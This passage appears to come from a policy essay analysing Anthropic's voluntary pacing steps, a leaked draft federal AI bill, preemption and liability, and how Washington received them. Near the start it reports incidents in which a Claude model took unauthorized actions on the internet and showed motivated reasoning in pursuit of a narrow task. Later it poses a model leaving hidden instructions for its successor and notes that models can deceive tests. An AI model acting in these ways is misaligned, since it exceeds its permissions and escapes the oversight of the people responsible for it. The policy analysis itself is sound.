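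But the company did have known problems to work on. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, discussed break-ins by Anthropic's models that the company had disclosed in July, and another incident that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported on August 4. In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet. Both sets of tests used models without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, but the British testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so a misconfigured environment could not explain its actions. Anthropic concluded that the incidents reflected a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A more capable model with those two faults could do more damage, so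 reducing them would be an obvious use of the extra weeks.

In recent months, Nolan reports, Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff indefinitely to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Most came from the teams for pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running trained models). More than 100 others are now making the same move. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, they include several of the company's most senior capabilities leads.

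These staff moves could slow capabilities research more than the pretraining delay does. Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic had 1,000 people working on capabilities, moved 100 of them and didn't replace them. If people and AI each did half of the labour, total labour would fall by 5%. Research would be almost 3% slower by the formula Tadepalli uses, and about ten days behind after a year. Lifland estimates that the six-week pretraining delay sets research back by only two to three days. The real effect of the staff moves could be larger, because senior leaders decide which experiments are worth running, or smaller, if Anthropic hires replacements. Either way, the company gains more than 100 people for safety work.

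Amodei writes that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It is also using restricted computing clusters, which presumably limit who can reach the machines that hold the model weights. Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*, adds that the company is replacing outside suppliers' software with its own code. This would prevent a thief from reaching the weights through a flaw in a supplier's product, but the new code will also have flaws, and fewer outsiders will have looked for them.

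The figure of 18,000 is hard to interpret. A security issue can be anything from an outdated program on an unimportant machine to a flaw that lets someone copy a whole model. The figure also means that Anthropic's systems had more than 18,000 issues to begin with, and it doesn't show how many remain.

### The 14-day wait

According to the text that Häggström quotes, Anthropic will wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" before using it for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". Safety and security work may continue during that time, as under the proposed law. Model B from the earlier example, which finished training on March 1, could start helping with Model C on March 15. Under the law that Amodei proposes, it could not start until April 30 or May 30.

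The rule's strictness will depend on how Anthropic interprets it. It covers research "aimed at" improving capabilities, so it would probably allow an alignment project that happened to make the next model more capable, although Dean and Larsen would class that project as capabilities research. The 14 days also begin only after training, so on a literal reading, researchers could use a nearly finished version for capabilities work until training ended, then stop for two weeks. That would largely defeat the rule's purpose, and Anthropic could prohibit it by adding a sentence to the rule.

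As with the proposed law, it also matters whose frontier a model has to advance. If Anthropic means the industry's frontier, a new Claude model that only matched a rival's best model would not require a wait.

Two weeks is much shorter than the 60 or 90 days that Amodei recommends to lawmakers. The main reason is presumably competition. A legally required wait would slow all the leading American companies, while Anthropic's voluntary wait slows only Anthropic. If its lead is only a few months, waiting 90 days with each new model could soon erase it.

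Amodei calls the wait an experiment and says it may grow longer. Anthropic will have to decide which projects count as capabilities research and what to do when an engineer breaks the rule by accident. If it published what it learned, Congress could write a better law. For example, if Anthropic's managers often disagreed about how to classify a project, lawmakers would know that the exception for safety work needed a stricter definition.

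The 14-day wait is much weaker as a safety measure. Testers can run a set of standard tests in two weeks, but if they find something strange on the tenth day, they have only four days left to understand it. Anthropic could keep the model out of research for longer, as it did when it delayed the full internal deployment. That earlier restriction seems better suited to safety because Anthropic tied it to testing and monitoring instead of a number of days. Combining the two rules would be stronger than using either alone. Researchers could then use a new model for capabilities work only after 14 days had passed and testers had resolved any serious findings.

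### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

A few weeks before the essay appeared, Anthropic said it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, Constantin reports. The company sets such thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities. By its August risk report, Anthropic had revised the threshold for automated AI research.

The August dispute was about whether AI had doubled the speed of research. In the public version of its report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up but said it was less than twofold. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, which METR read. Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two.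 METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR based one of its two November reports on internal data that Anthropic provided over about 11 weeks and on interviews with employees. METR found that progress had doubled in speed over a year. This supports Anthropic's later statement but does not quite confirm it, because METR's figure includes every cause of faster progress, while the August figure was for AI's contribution alone.

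The more a new model helps with research, the more progress a company gives up by leaving it unused, so each day of waiting now slows Anthropic more than it would have a year ago. But at twice last year's speed, Anthropic's models improve as much in two weeks as they used to in four, so safety researchers have half as long to study each step in capability unless AI speeds up their work just as much.

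Crossing the threshold also makes a wait as short as 14 days harder to justify. Amodei's first reason for pacing, in September, was that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and his company has since confirmed that this is happening on a dramatic scale. The wait is the only one of the four measures that sets a standing rule for using new models in capabilities research. Anthropic wrote the threshold, revised it, decided when it had crossed it and chose the response, so critics understandably want someone else to have a say.

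### What outsiders can check

The release pause is the easiest measure to check, because anyone can see whether a new frontier model goes on general release. But outsiders can't tell when Anthropic would otherwise have launched the model, or whether the classifiers were the real reason for the delay. Once a model came out, they could test the classifiers by trying to get harmful help from it.

Outsiders can't observe the pretraining delay. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asks whether Anthropic may have just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the six weeks on their later training anyway. The "delay" would then be an ordinary gap between two large runs. Another commenter, Jacob Young, replies that after such a public announcement, using the delay as cover for racing ahead would be egregious, and that someone inside the company would blow the whistle. This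 is a good argument against an outright lie, but it is less convincing if the schedule would have slipped by a few weeks anyway, since employees might not see anything to report.

Embedded evaluators could settle the question by looking at Anthropic's plans from before the decision and at records of how it used its chips in November and December. In November, METR had to leave out most of its best evidence because Anthropic considered it useful to competitors, but confirming that Anthropic had planned a large run for that month and had not started it would reveal hardly anything. The evaluators could check the 14-day wait similarly.

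They could also ask the employees who changed teams what they are working on now, since someone can move from a pretraining team to an alignment team and keep doing much the same work. Deutscher reports that Amodei wants auditors to use simulated cyberattacks to test how well companies protect their weights. Anthropic could invite such an attack before January and publish the result, which would be far more informative about its security than the number of issues it has fixed.

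Anthropic's decision in January about whether to start pretraining will be the hardest to judge. Amodei says the company will delay further "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", which leaves Anthropic to decide what would satisfy it. If Anthropic published its standard in advance and let METR report whether it had met that standard, outsiders could tell whether the company started pretraining because it was ready or because the six weeks were over.

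### Whether the steps are large enough

Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If "a few months" means three, six weeks is about half the gap. A company that fell six weeks behind could lose customers to a rival with a better model.

Some of the delay's disadvantages for Anthropic are smaller than they look, because smaller-scale research continues and the company can use the chips for other work, such as serving customers. Deutscher reports that OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, has taken a similar step with its next flagship model, so Anthropic may lose little ground to it. Anthropic could still lose ground to Google DeepMind. According to Constantin, DeepMind credited self-improvement for the latest leap in its Gemini models a day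 before the essay came out.

Investors didn't seem to expect the delay to do Anthropic much harm. Nolan reports that the shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened, and Parekh gives a price of $98.85 in early trading, 19% above the offer price. If investors had believed that Anthropic was giving up half its lead, the price would more likely have fallen. They may have reasoned that Anthropic's revenue comes from the models already on sale, or that a federal law would hold back its competitors. The rumours about encryption could also have affected the price. The rise is therefore only weak evidence that the delay costs Anthropic little, and it doesn't show whether the delay makes anyone safer.

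The release pause may well be the most expensive of the four measures, because a company can't earn anything from a model it hasn't released. It also does the least to slow AI research. Anthropic's researchers could use an unreleased model to build its successor as soon as the 14 days ended, and the chips that would have served customers could go to research instead.

Critics who care about the speed of research are unimpressed. Häggström writes that the inadequacy of the 14-day offer "very nearly makes me speechless". Lifland considers the essay a step in the right direction but thinks it doesn't go far enough. Anthropic had already lost the trust of many people in AI safety. Several prominent researchers have broken with it in recent months, some because they think it has pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement. Nolan recounts that a few days before Anthropic went public,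 a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. On the day it went public, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, and Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company over safety, spoke to them.

RogerDearnaley, who also commented on StanislavKrym's post, thinks people should not judge Anthropic by the delay alone. He points to the staff moves and to the work on protecting the weights, which he considers long overdue. This defence is reasonable because the staff moves have no planned end. Protecting the weights would also help even if Anthropic never slowed down again, because a thief would not have to follow its rules.

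But Amodei judges the steps by what they cost Anthropic, while his critics judge them by how much time they give everyone to make AI safe. A six-week wait can be expensive for one company and still delay dangerous capabilities by only a few days. To satisfy the critics, Anthropic would have to wait much longer, or keep its next pretraining run on hold until people outside the company agreed that it was ready.

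## State law, liability and Anthropic's leaked draft bill

State legislatures can make rules for AI companies without waiting for Congress, and people injured by a company can sue it. A federal law could weaken both checks. Amodei writes that it should not, but a draft bill that leaked in October, which Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers, would have overridden several state laws.

### Floors and ceilings

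Preemption occurs when a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The Constitution puts valid federal law above state law, and Congress can decide how much state law to override. It can make a federal rule a floor, which every company must meet but states may exceed, or a ceiling, which prevents states from demanding more.

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* describes a proposal to make AI developers hire independent evaluators every four months to look for catastrophic risks. Suppose Massachusetts passed it and Congress required such an evaluation once a year. If the federal rule were a floor, the Massachusetts rule would still apply and developers would need three evaluations a year. If it were a ceiling, it would override the Massachusetts rule and developers would need only one.

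A federal ceiling spares companies from following many different state laws. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed California's SB 53, it wrote that it would rather have federal rules than a "patchwork of state regulations". Federal agencies also have far more expertise. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, doubts that Illinois can run a complicated auditing programme for technology companies in other states. He would accept "one-to-one" preemption, in which state laws on auditing, transparency and incident reports give way to strong federal rules on the same subjects. But if the federal audits turned out to be lax, states could not require better ones, as they could under a federal floor.

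Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a floor, with states free to go further "in most areas", but he doesn't name the exceptions. The best clue is Anthony Cimino's October defence of the draft, which appears in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, thought common federal standards made sense for public disclosure of testing and for incident reporting. Both are among the main duties in SB 53, so a law that was "mainly" a floor could still replace much of what the states have done so far.

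### What lawsuits can do

Someone who sues an AI company for negligence has to show that it owed them reasonable care, that it failed to take it, and that this failure caused their injury. If several parties were at fault, a court can divide the damages among them. Amodei wants to keep this system. He writes, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that a company should be liable for damage caused by its carelessness, and that obeying AI legislation should not protect it from lawsuits.

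Suppose that on day 88 of a 90-day wait, testers find that Model B has tried to leave hidden instructions for its successor. The company starts using Model B to work on Model C on day 91, and Model C later breaks into a bank's computers. The company obeyed the waiting period, but a jury could still decide that a careful company would have investigated first. If compliance protected the company from liability, the bank would get nothing, and companies would have less reason to do more than the legal minimum.

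Anthropic has taken the same side in a state legislature. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have shielded frontier developers from lawsuits over disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did more than $1 billion in property damage. Anthropic opposed the bill, which would have removed liability for the kind of disaster that worries Amodei most.

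Amodei also rejects the view that liability is enough on its own. The American judge Learned Hand gave the standard account of reasonable care in 1947. A defendant is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of a precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a safety measure costs $2 billion and cuts the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe from 0.2% to 0.1%. It prevents an expected loss of $10 billion, so a company that leaves it out is negligent. But a company worth $1 trillion can't pay more than about $1 trillion in damages. The measure therefore saves the company itself only $1 billion, half of what it costs. A company that cared only about money would skip it, even if it were certain to lose in court. And if the catastrophe killed everyone, there would be no court.

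Victims would also struggle to prove their case. If a terrorist built a biological weapon with a model's help, the developer's lawyers would argue that he could have learned the same things from a rival's model or a textbook. Amodei's other principles would help victims, because risk assessments and evaluators' reports would show what the company knew.

Negligence law does even less to limit the speed of development. A court asks how carefully a company built a model, and would rarely ask whether it should have waited a year. If careful work at full speed still left a 5% chance of disaster, a company could probably take that risk without being negligent. Strict liability would at least make the company pay for harm resulting from the remaining risk, however careful it had been. Amodei doesn't ask for strict liability because he wants courts to divide responsibility according to fault.

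### The draft that Politico revealed

Politico published the confidential draft on October 16. Anthropic confirmed it was genuine, and a spokesperson said it contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

The government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's controls.

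Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine the companies and their frontier models. The companies could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators who found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have to report it to Commerce within 72 hours of completing their assessment. On a literal reading, an evaluator who found the risk in the first week of a two-month assessment could wait until the end to report it.

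Commerce would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to stop the model. No other federal department or agency could suspend the model's development, deployment or internal use (TechSpot, 2026, *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*). The draft would also override state laws on public disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety and civil rights (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Mowshowitz, by contrast, could accept federal law overriding state laws on child safety, deepfakes and content labels, but not those on frontier models.

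#### The threshold for blocking

Cimino said that Anthropic had taken the threshold directly from California law. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* describes a House draft with much the same numbers. That draft grew into the FRONTIER Act, the bill by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan that critics preferred to Anthropic's. But SB 53, the California law, uses the numbers to define the risks that a company must assess and disclose, while Anthropic's draft would use them to decide when the government may act. A high threshold does much more damage in the second case.

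The Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, so to block the model afterwards, Commerce would have had to show that something far worse was imminent. Amodei thought such an event might be 6 to 12 months away, which a judge could find foreseeable but not imminent. Cimino conceded that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds".

#### The judge

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. The court would also have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He noted that it didn't require the court to consider how the public might be harmed if the model weren't blocked.

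Anthropic had a recent reason to want a judge involved. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it for everyone. Bullock points out that the government had to use powers designed for other purposes, and that Anthropic got no due process. Cimino argues that a power to halt models needs safeguards against abuse, and compares the draft's procedure to emergency action on workplace safety and chemical risks.

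Mowshowitz replies that under the workplace law an official can get a temporary court order without notifying the employer. He wants the government to be able to take down a dangerous model immediately, with the company able to challenge the decision quickly in court. This seems the better design, because a company that has to withdraw a safe model for two weeks loses revenue, while the damage from an unsafe one may be irreversible. Aviation, the model for Amodei's testing proposals, works similarly. In 2019 the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX by emergency order, without first having to win a case against Boeing.

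#### Self-certified evaluators and state law

Anthropic's draft set no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Bullock predicted that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The draft would also have relied on evaluators to warn the Commerce Department, so a lax one could have left the government with no case to take to court. The FRONTIER Act would license evaluators.

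Hashim writes that Anthropic's draft would have overridden California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, and that the FRONTIER Act would too. But Anthropic's draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make dangerous models harder to stop than under existing law.

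Cimino said the draft preserved state common law on liability. Victims could therefore still have claimed damages after a disaster, but a state court could not have prevented one by suspending the model. His two precedents for preemption, nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices, show how much the wording matters even for damages. In 1984 the Supreme Court let a jury award punitive damages against a nuclear company even though only federal rules governed nuclear safety. In 2008 it held that federal approval of a medical device barred many lawsuits against the manufacturer.

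Commerce also could never have set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. With state laws preempted, only Congress could have tightened the rules. Hashim finds this indefensible for a company whose co-founder Jack Clark thinks full recursive self-improvement might come next year. But he praises the draft's provisions on company security, and its coverage of escaped models and automated AI research, which he considers improvements on the FRONTIER Act.

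Anthropic promised within days to revise the preemption clause, which Cimino called "not precise enough". The new version would make clear that states keep an important role in areas such as standards for evaluators and a company's ability to shut down its models. He offered only to keep talking about blocking.

### The draft and the essay compared

| Subject | Draft revealed in October | Essay of November 30 |
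|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Evaluators who register with Commerce and certify themselves | Government agencies, or organisations they license |
| Evaluators' access | Periodic evaluations | Embedded evaluators with access close to an employee's |
| Reporting | Evaluators tell Commerce of imminent risks within 72 hours | Developers tell the public of serious incidents |
| Grounds for blocking | Imminent risk above the damage or casualty threshold, from three listed causes | "Unacceptable risk to the public" |
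| What the government can stop | Release or use | Commercial release, internal deployment or training |
| Who decides | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | The government, through a defined administrative process |
| Wait before a model helps build its successor | None | 60 to 90 days at first |
| Slowing the whole frontier | No provision | Blocking at capability thresholds, or a compute cap |
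| State law | Overrides state rules on frontier AI | Mainly a floor |
| Damages claims | Remain possible | Remain possible, and compliance is no defence |

The essay is stronger on nearly every point, but it is only an outline. "Unacceptable risk" could also become a demanding standard once lawyers define it.

Cimino explained some of the gaps by saying that Anthropic was still working out whether and how to turn the pacing ideas into law. That accounts for the missing waiting period but not the self-certified evaluators, because Amodei had already proposed in June that the government authorise and inspect private testers. Anthropic's June framework would also have let governments act against models with a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", backed by penalties tied to a company's global revenue (The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*).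 The draft's "imminent" standard is much harder to meet than "significant". The draft was weaker than both what Anthropic had proposed four months earlier and what Amodei would propose six weeks later.

### Amodei's reply in December

Amodei returned to the subject in a long post on X. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) dates the post to Monday, December 7, but it was still Sunday night in California when the Chinese news site Phoenix published a full translation in *Training Claude While Putting the Brakes on AI?* (2026). Neither article names the critic he was answering, whom he thanks, along with colleagues, for working towards strong guardrails. His reply suggests the critic had argued that Anthropic would not support in practice what Amodei had just proposed, and that its past lobbying had also fallen short of its public positions.

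Amodei strongly disagreed. He wrote that Anthropic would support all five principles, with federal preemption mainly as a floor, and that this would soon be clear.

Amodei took responsibility for two mistakes: Anthropic should not have made the draft look like a complete bill, and the preemption language was too broad. He had not read the draft. Some congressional offices had asked for the June framework in legal form, and he told his team to go ahead, but he did not consider the text even an opening position for negotiations. If it had been a serious attempt to pass a bill, he wrote, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks in Washington.

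This is believable but not very reassuring. The company's spokesperson still said in October that Congress should act on these policies, and a congressional office that received the text had little reason not to treat it as a request. Amodei also maintained that Anthropic had always advocated exactly what its frameworks and essays set out, but the draft departed from them, even if by accident.

He still defends the courts. He argued that an agency that can block models at will may never have to develop a rigorous process, and may end up approving more models than one that has to justify its decisions to a judge. That could be true of routine approvals, but he named no agency that behaves this way. His argument also doesn't address Mowshowitz's proposal to let judges review a decision soon after it takes effect.

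#### SB 1047

Amodei traces his approach to SB 1047, an earlier California bill on frontier models, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. AI safety advocates were excited about the bill, but Anthropic concluded that all the large AI companies hated it and that it would almost certainly fail unless at least one of them was neutral. For several weeks, Amodei spent hours a day asking the other companies about their concerns, drafting alternatives, and writing most of a letter proposing amendments. He says the companies nearly softened their opposition but found even the amended bill too strict. Anthropic then published a letter of cautious support, and Amodei called Newsom.

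Amodei recalls attacks from both sides, including what he describes as mafia-style threats from an investor who wanted Anthropic to oppose the bill outright. He thinks safety advocates misread the politics and, by pushing too strong a bill and making it partisan, unintentionally helped build the anti-regulation coalition of 2025 and 2026.

Many of those advocates thought Anthropic had weakened the bill. One of its main requests was to narrow the state's power to act before a model caused harm, and legislators largely agreed. The veto is consistent with Amodei's judgement that the original had no chance, but it also means the concession did not get the bill into law. His claim about the coalition is harder to test, since AI investors had commercial reasons to organise against regulation whatever the advocates did.

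#### SB 53 and later lobbying

KQED reported in September 2025 that Anthropic was the first large AI company to endorse SB 53. Critics call the law weak. Amodei replies that Anthropic had prepared a stronger draft, and that the bill's author had to compromise to get at least one other large company to stay neutral. Mowshowitz records that Amodei had already told Calvin in October that Anthropic was "not the limiting factor". Anthropic could help settle the matter by publishing its stronger draft.

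Amodei says SB 53 made it possible to pursue stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. He also thinks Anthropic played a key part in Illinois's SB 315, which he considers the strongest law in the country. The example is awkward because Anthropic's own draft bill would have overridden SB 315, among other laws.

His account of the federal fight has more outside support. In 2025 Anthropic lobbied Congress against a bill to stop states from regulating AI, which irritated the White House (Albergotti, 2025, *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill*). In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First, a group backing candidates who favour AI safety rules. Public First's main opponent, Leading the Future, planned to spend $125 million that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026).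 Anthropic's lobbying and large donation in defence of state laws make it harder to believe that it secretly wanted those laws gone.

But in late October, Newsquawk (2026) relayed a report by Punchbowl, a Washington news outlet, that disagreements with Anthropic had put a federal bill on advanced AI on hold when Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing it. Whether that counts against Anthropic depends on what the company objected to.

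Amodei says he will be deeply involved in state and federal lobbying over the coming months. He isn't sure that Anthropic will draft legal text again, but says it will support bills or propose amendments depending on how well each bill fits his principles. He says most of its earlier lobbying was private, which is partly why people disagree so much about its aims. If Anthropic published the amendments it asks for, critics could compare them with the essay.

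## Reception in Washington and the Congress of January 2027

Amodei can make Anthropic wait 14 days, but only Congress can require all American companies to wait 60 or 90 days. A new Congress convenes five weeks after the essay's publication. Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, and the incoming Democratic majority wants to regulate it, but much of the early commentary on his proposals was hostile.

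### The first responses

In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, a post for the conservative magazine National Review, Terry (2026) writes that Amodei has again asked the government to impose "his own proposed regulations" on all frontier companies. The magazine summed up the response as "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". That matches the response in the conservative press, but many people outside Anthropic like parts of the outline, and the safety advocates who criticize it mostly want something stronger.

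Early coverage quoted few elected Republicans, investors or rival executives by name, although some may have commented elsewhere. It is therefore too early to count votes for a pacing bill. OpenAI's leaders published their own proposal the same day, but supporting limits in general doesn't commit the company to Amodei's version.

The best-known critic so far is David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser. On November 30 he warned that a safety law could burden small developers and so favour rich ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). In early December the same outlet ran a headline about an unnamed White House adviser who thought Anthropic's rules could burden startups. The adviser may have been Sacks again, and the remark doesn't commit the president, whoever made it.

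In the Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026), analyst Geoffrey Douglas finds it odd that Amodei doesn't trust AI companies to regulate themselves but trusts the federal government to do it. He quotes Amodei's admissions from September that smarter models are better at deceiving tests, and that researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what goes on inside them. He argues that officials almost certainly understand no more than the researchers do, and that they lack the decades of experience with plane crashes and drug side effects that aviation and medicine regulators can draw on.

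Douglas is right that officials would often have to guess. But if nobody can reliably tell whether a model is safe, leaving the decision to the company that profits from it doesn't help. Officials also wouldn't need to understand a model to enforce a fixed waiting period.

Douglas also objects that the government could stop a company from developing a model without showing that the model posed an imminent danger. In October, safety advocates attacked Anthropic's draft bill for requiring that proof. Amodei has since moved towards their position, which will make it harder for him to win over conservatives like Douglas.

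### Whether Anthropic is writing its own rules

Critics on both the right and the left suspect Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Strom (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei*, an article for the conservative site Hot Air, discusses the company's influence on AI regulation under the headline "Keep It All in the Family". From the left, Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, called Trump a fool in September for saying no regulation was needed, but didn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

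Karpf made the fullest version of the charge, also in September. He believes Amodei has a conscience and means what he writes. But he thinks Amodei's commercial ambitions come first, and that the proposals "all benefit Anthropic" and will change whenever they hinder the company. In his view, Amodei wants the government to require the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, which would give it an advantage over competitors that don't. Karpf would rather the government use its existing powers. He cites Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden and thinks the commission could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

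Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that an evaluator with the same skills, working in the same office for a fifth of the pay, would eventually apply for one of those jobs and would hesitate to annoy a future employer. If the evaluators earned as much as Anthropic's staff, the money would probably come from people who had invested in the company. He compares the evaluators to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which approved the energy company Enron's accounts before Enron collapsed in 2001.

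Congress has dealt with this problem before. In 2000, Andersen earned about $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for other services, so it risked losing a lot of money if it was strict. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling most other services to the companies they audit, and made them wait a year before taking a senior financial job at a client. Similar rules would suit AI evaluators, and would answer Karpf's point about job applications better than anything in Amodei's outline. They might also exclude Accenture, which makes money by helping businesses deploy AI.

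Whether the proposals "all benefit Anthropic" is easier to judge now that there is a longer list of them.

| Provision | How it could help Anthropic | How it could hurt Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments and testing | Rivals with weaker procedures would have more to build | Officials could block its models |
| Embedded evaluators | It already has some | It could lose the right to choose them |
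| 60-to-90-day wait | Rivals would have to wait too | It would wait more than four times as long as now, and would lose most when it was ahead |
| Blocking at capability thresholds | It has already moved many staff to safety work | It could be the first company to reach a threshold |
| Federal rules as a floor | No clear benefit | It would have to obey stricter state laws as well |
| No protection from lawsuits | No clear benefit | Victims could sue it even if it had obeyed the law |
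| Chip export bills | They would hold back its Chinese competitors | Little, since it doesn't sell chips |

This list doesn't support a claim as strong as Karpf's. If Anthropic only wanted an advantage, it would have asked for mandatory evaluators, chip controls, and a federal law that overrode state laws and protected it from lawsuits. Its October draft was closer to that, since it would have overridden several state laws and had no waiting period. Karpf could fairly say the draft confirmed his prediction that the proposals would change.

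A rule can help Anthropic and still make AI safer, so legislators should be most suspicious of rules that would burden its rivals without doing much for safety. For example, if Congress defined proper access for evaluators by copying METR's present arrangement, Anthropic would not have to change anything, even if another arrangement worked better. Competing companies and independent experts could point out such clauses if Congress consulted them before settling the text.

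In September, Sacks suggested a simpler test of sincerity, telling the leading companies to slow down without asking for anything in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He wanted product liability to discipline AI companies and opposed requiring them to get official approval. Anthropic has since slowed down a little on its own. But Anthropic's sincerity would not slow OpenAI or Google, and people usually sue only after they have been harmed.

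### Whether the rules would shut out small companies

*Anthropic Armageddon*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece that predates the essay, argues that complicated compliance rules suit a company of Anthropic's size, which can hire people to understand and follow them. It says the rules become barriers to entry because "a ten-person start-up cannot" do the same. It also warns that suppressing open-source models would leave business customers little choice but to buy access from a company such as Anthropic.

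Amodei replies that his framework would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Whether that protects startups depends on how the law defines the frontier. A common measure is the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs), or elementary calculations, used to train a model. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Anthropic's October draft treated any model above 10²⁵ FLOPs as a frontier model. Sacks objects that today's leading models take about 10²⁷, 100 times as many.

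A rough calculation shows how much this matters. One of Nvidia's H100 chips might perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. A model at the draft's threshold would therefore need

10²⁵ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds

or about 7 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs $14 million, which a promising startup can raise. A model at 10²⁷ FLOPs would cost $1.4 billion.

If each company also had to pay for six embedded evaluators, the number METR has at Anthropic, it would spend $2.4 million a year at the $400,000 per evaluator that Karpf mentions. That is about 17% of the cost of the smaller training run but less than 0.2% of the cost of the larger one. As computing gets cheaper, more startups would exceed the fixed threshold, which is presumably why Sacks wrote that the draft would "eventually" cover most of Silicon Valley.

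He is right about the threshold, but Congress can fix it without weakening the rest of the law. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOPs and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Congress could combine a higher threshold with a revenue test like California's. It would also need a way to cover unusually capable models trained with little computing power. Sacks himself wrote in October that some of the draft's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", so he and Amodei may disagree less than the headlines suggest.

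### Whether the voluntary steps are publicity

In June 2026, Axios predicted in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* that Amodei's ideas would draw accusations of using frightening scenarios as a marketing ploy. Terry writes that Amodei "touted" Anthropic's voluntary steps. Before the share sale, Karpf wrote that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

Investors' reactions give this charge some support. EconoTimes reported on December 1 that the investment firm Wedbush didn't expect the essay to materially change Anthropic's revenue, computing costs or computing needs in the near term. A company giving up a lot would probably see a change in at least one of these. But a model that starts training in January would bring in little revenue before the spring anyway, so revenue lost by delaying it wouldn't show up yet. Wedbush's estimate also leaves out what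 Anthropic loses by taking more than 100 people off other work.

Good publicity is also part of Amodei's plan, because his race to the top works only if people outside Anthropic notice its good practices. A step that Anthropic takes partly for its reputation can still make AI safer if the company follows through, and embedded evaluators could check whether it does.

Publicity may not be enough to make other companies follow. EconoTimes reports that Zarkesh, a former Anthropic researcher, argued in early December that the company's safety standards may have limited reach if rival labs lack trust, communication and shared standards. That is a better reason not to rely on voluntary steps than the suspicion that Anthropic enjoys the attention. It also supports passing a law, which competitors would have to obey whether or not they trusted Anthropic.

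### The midterms and the polls

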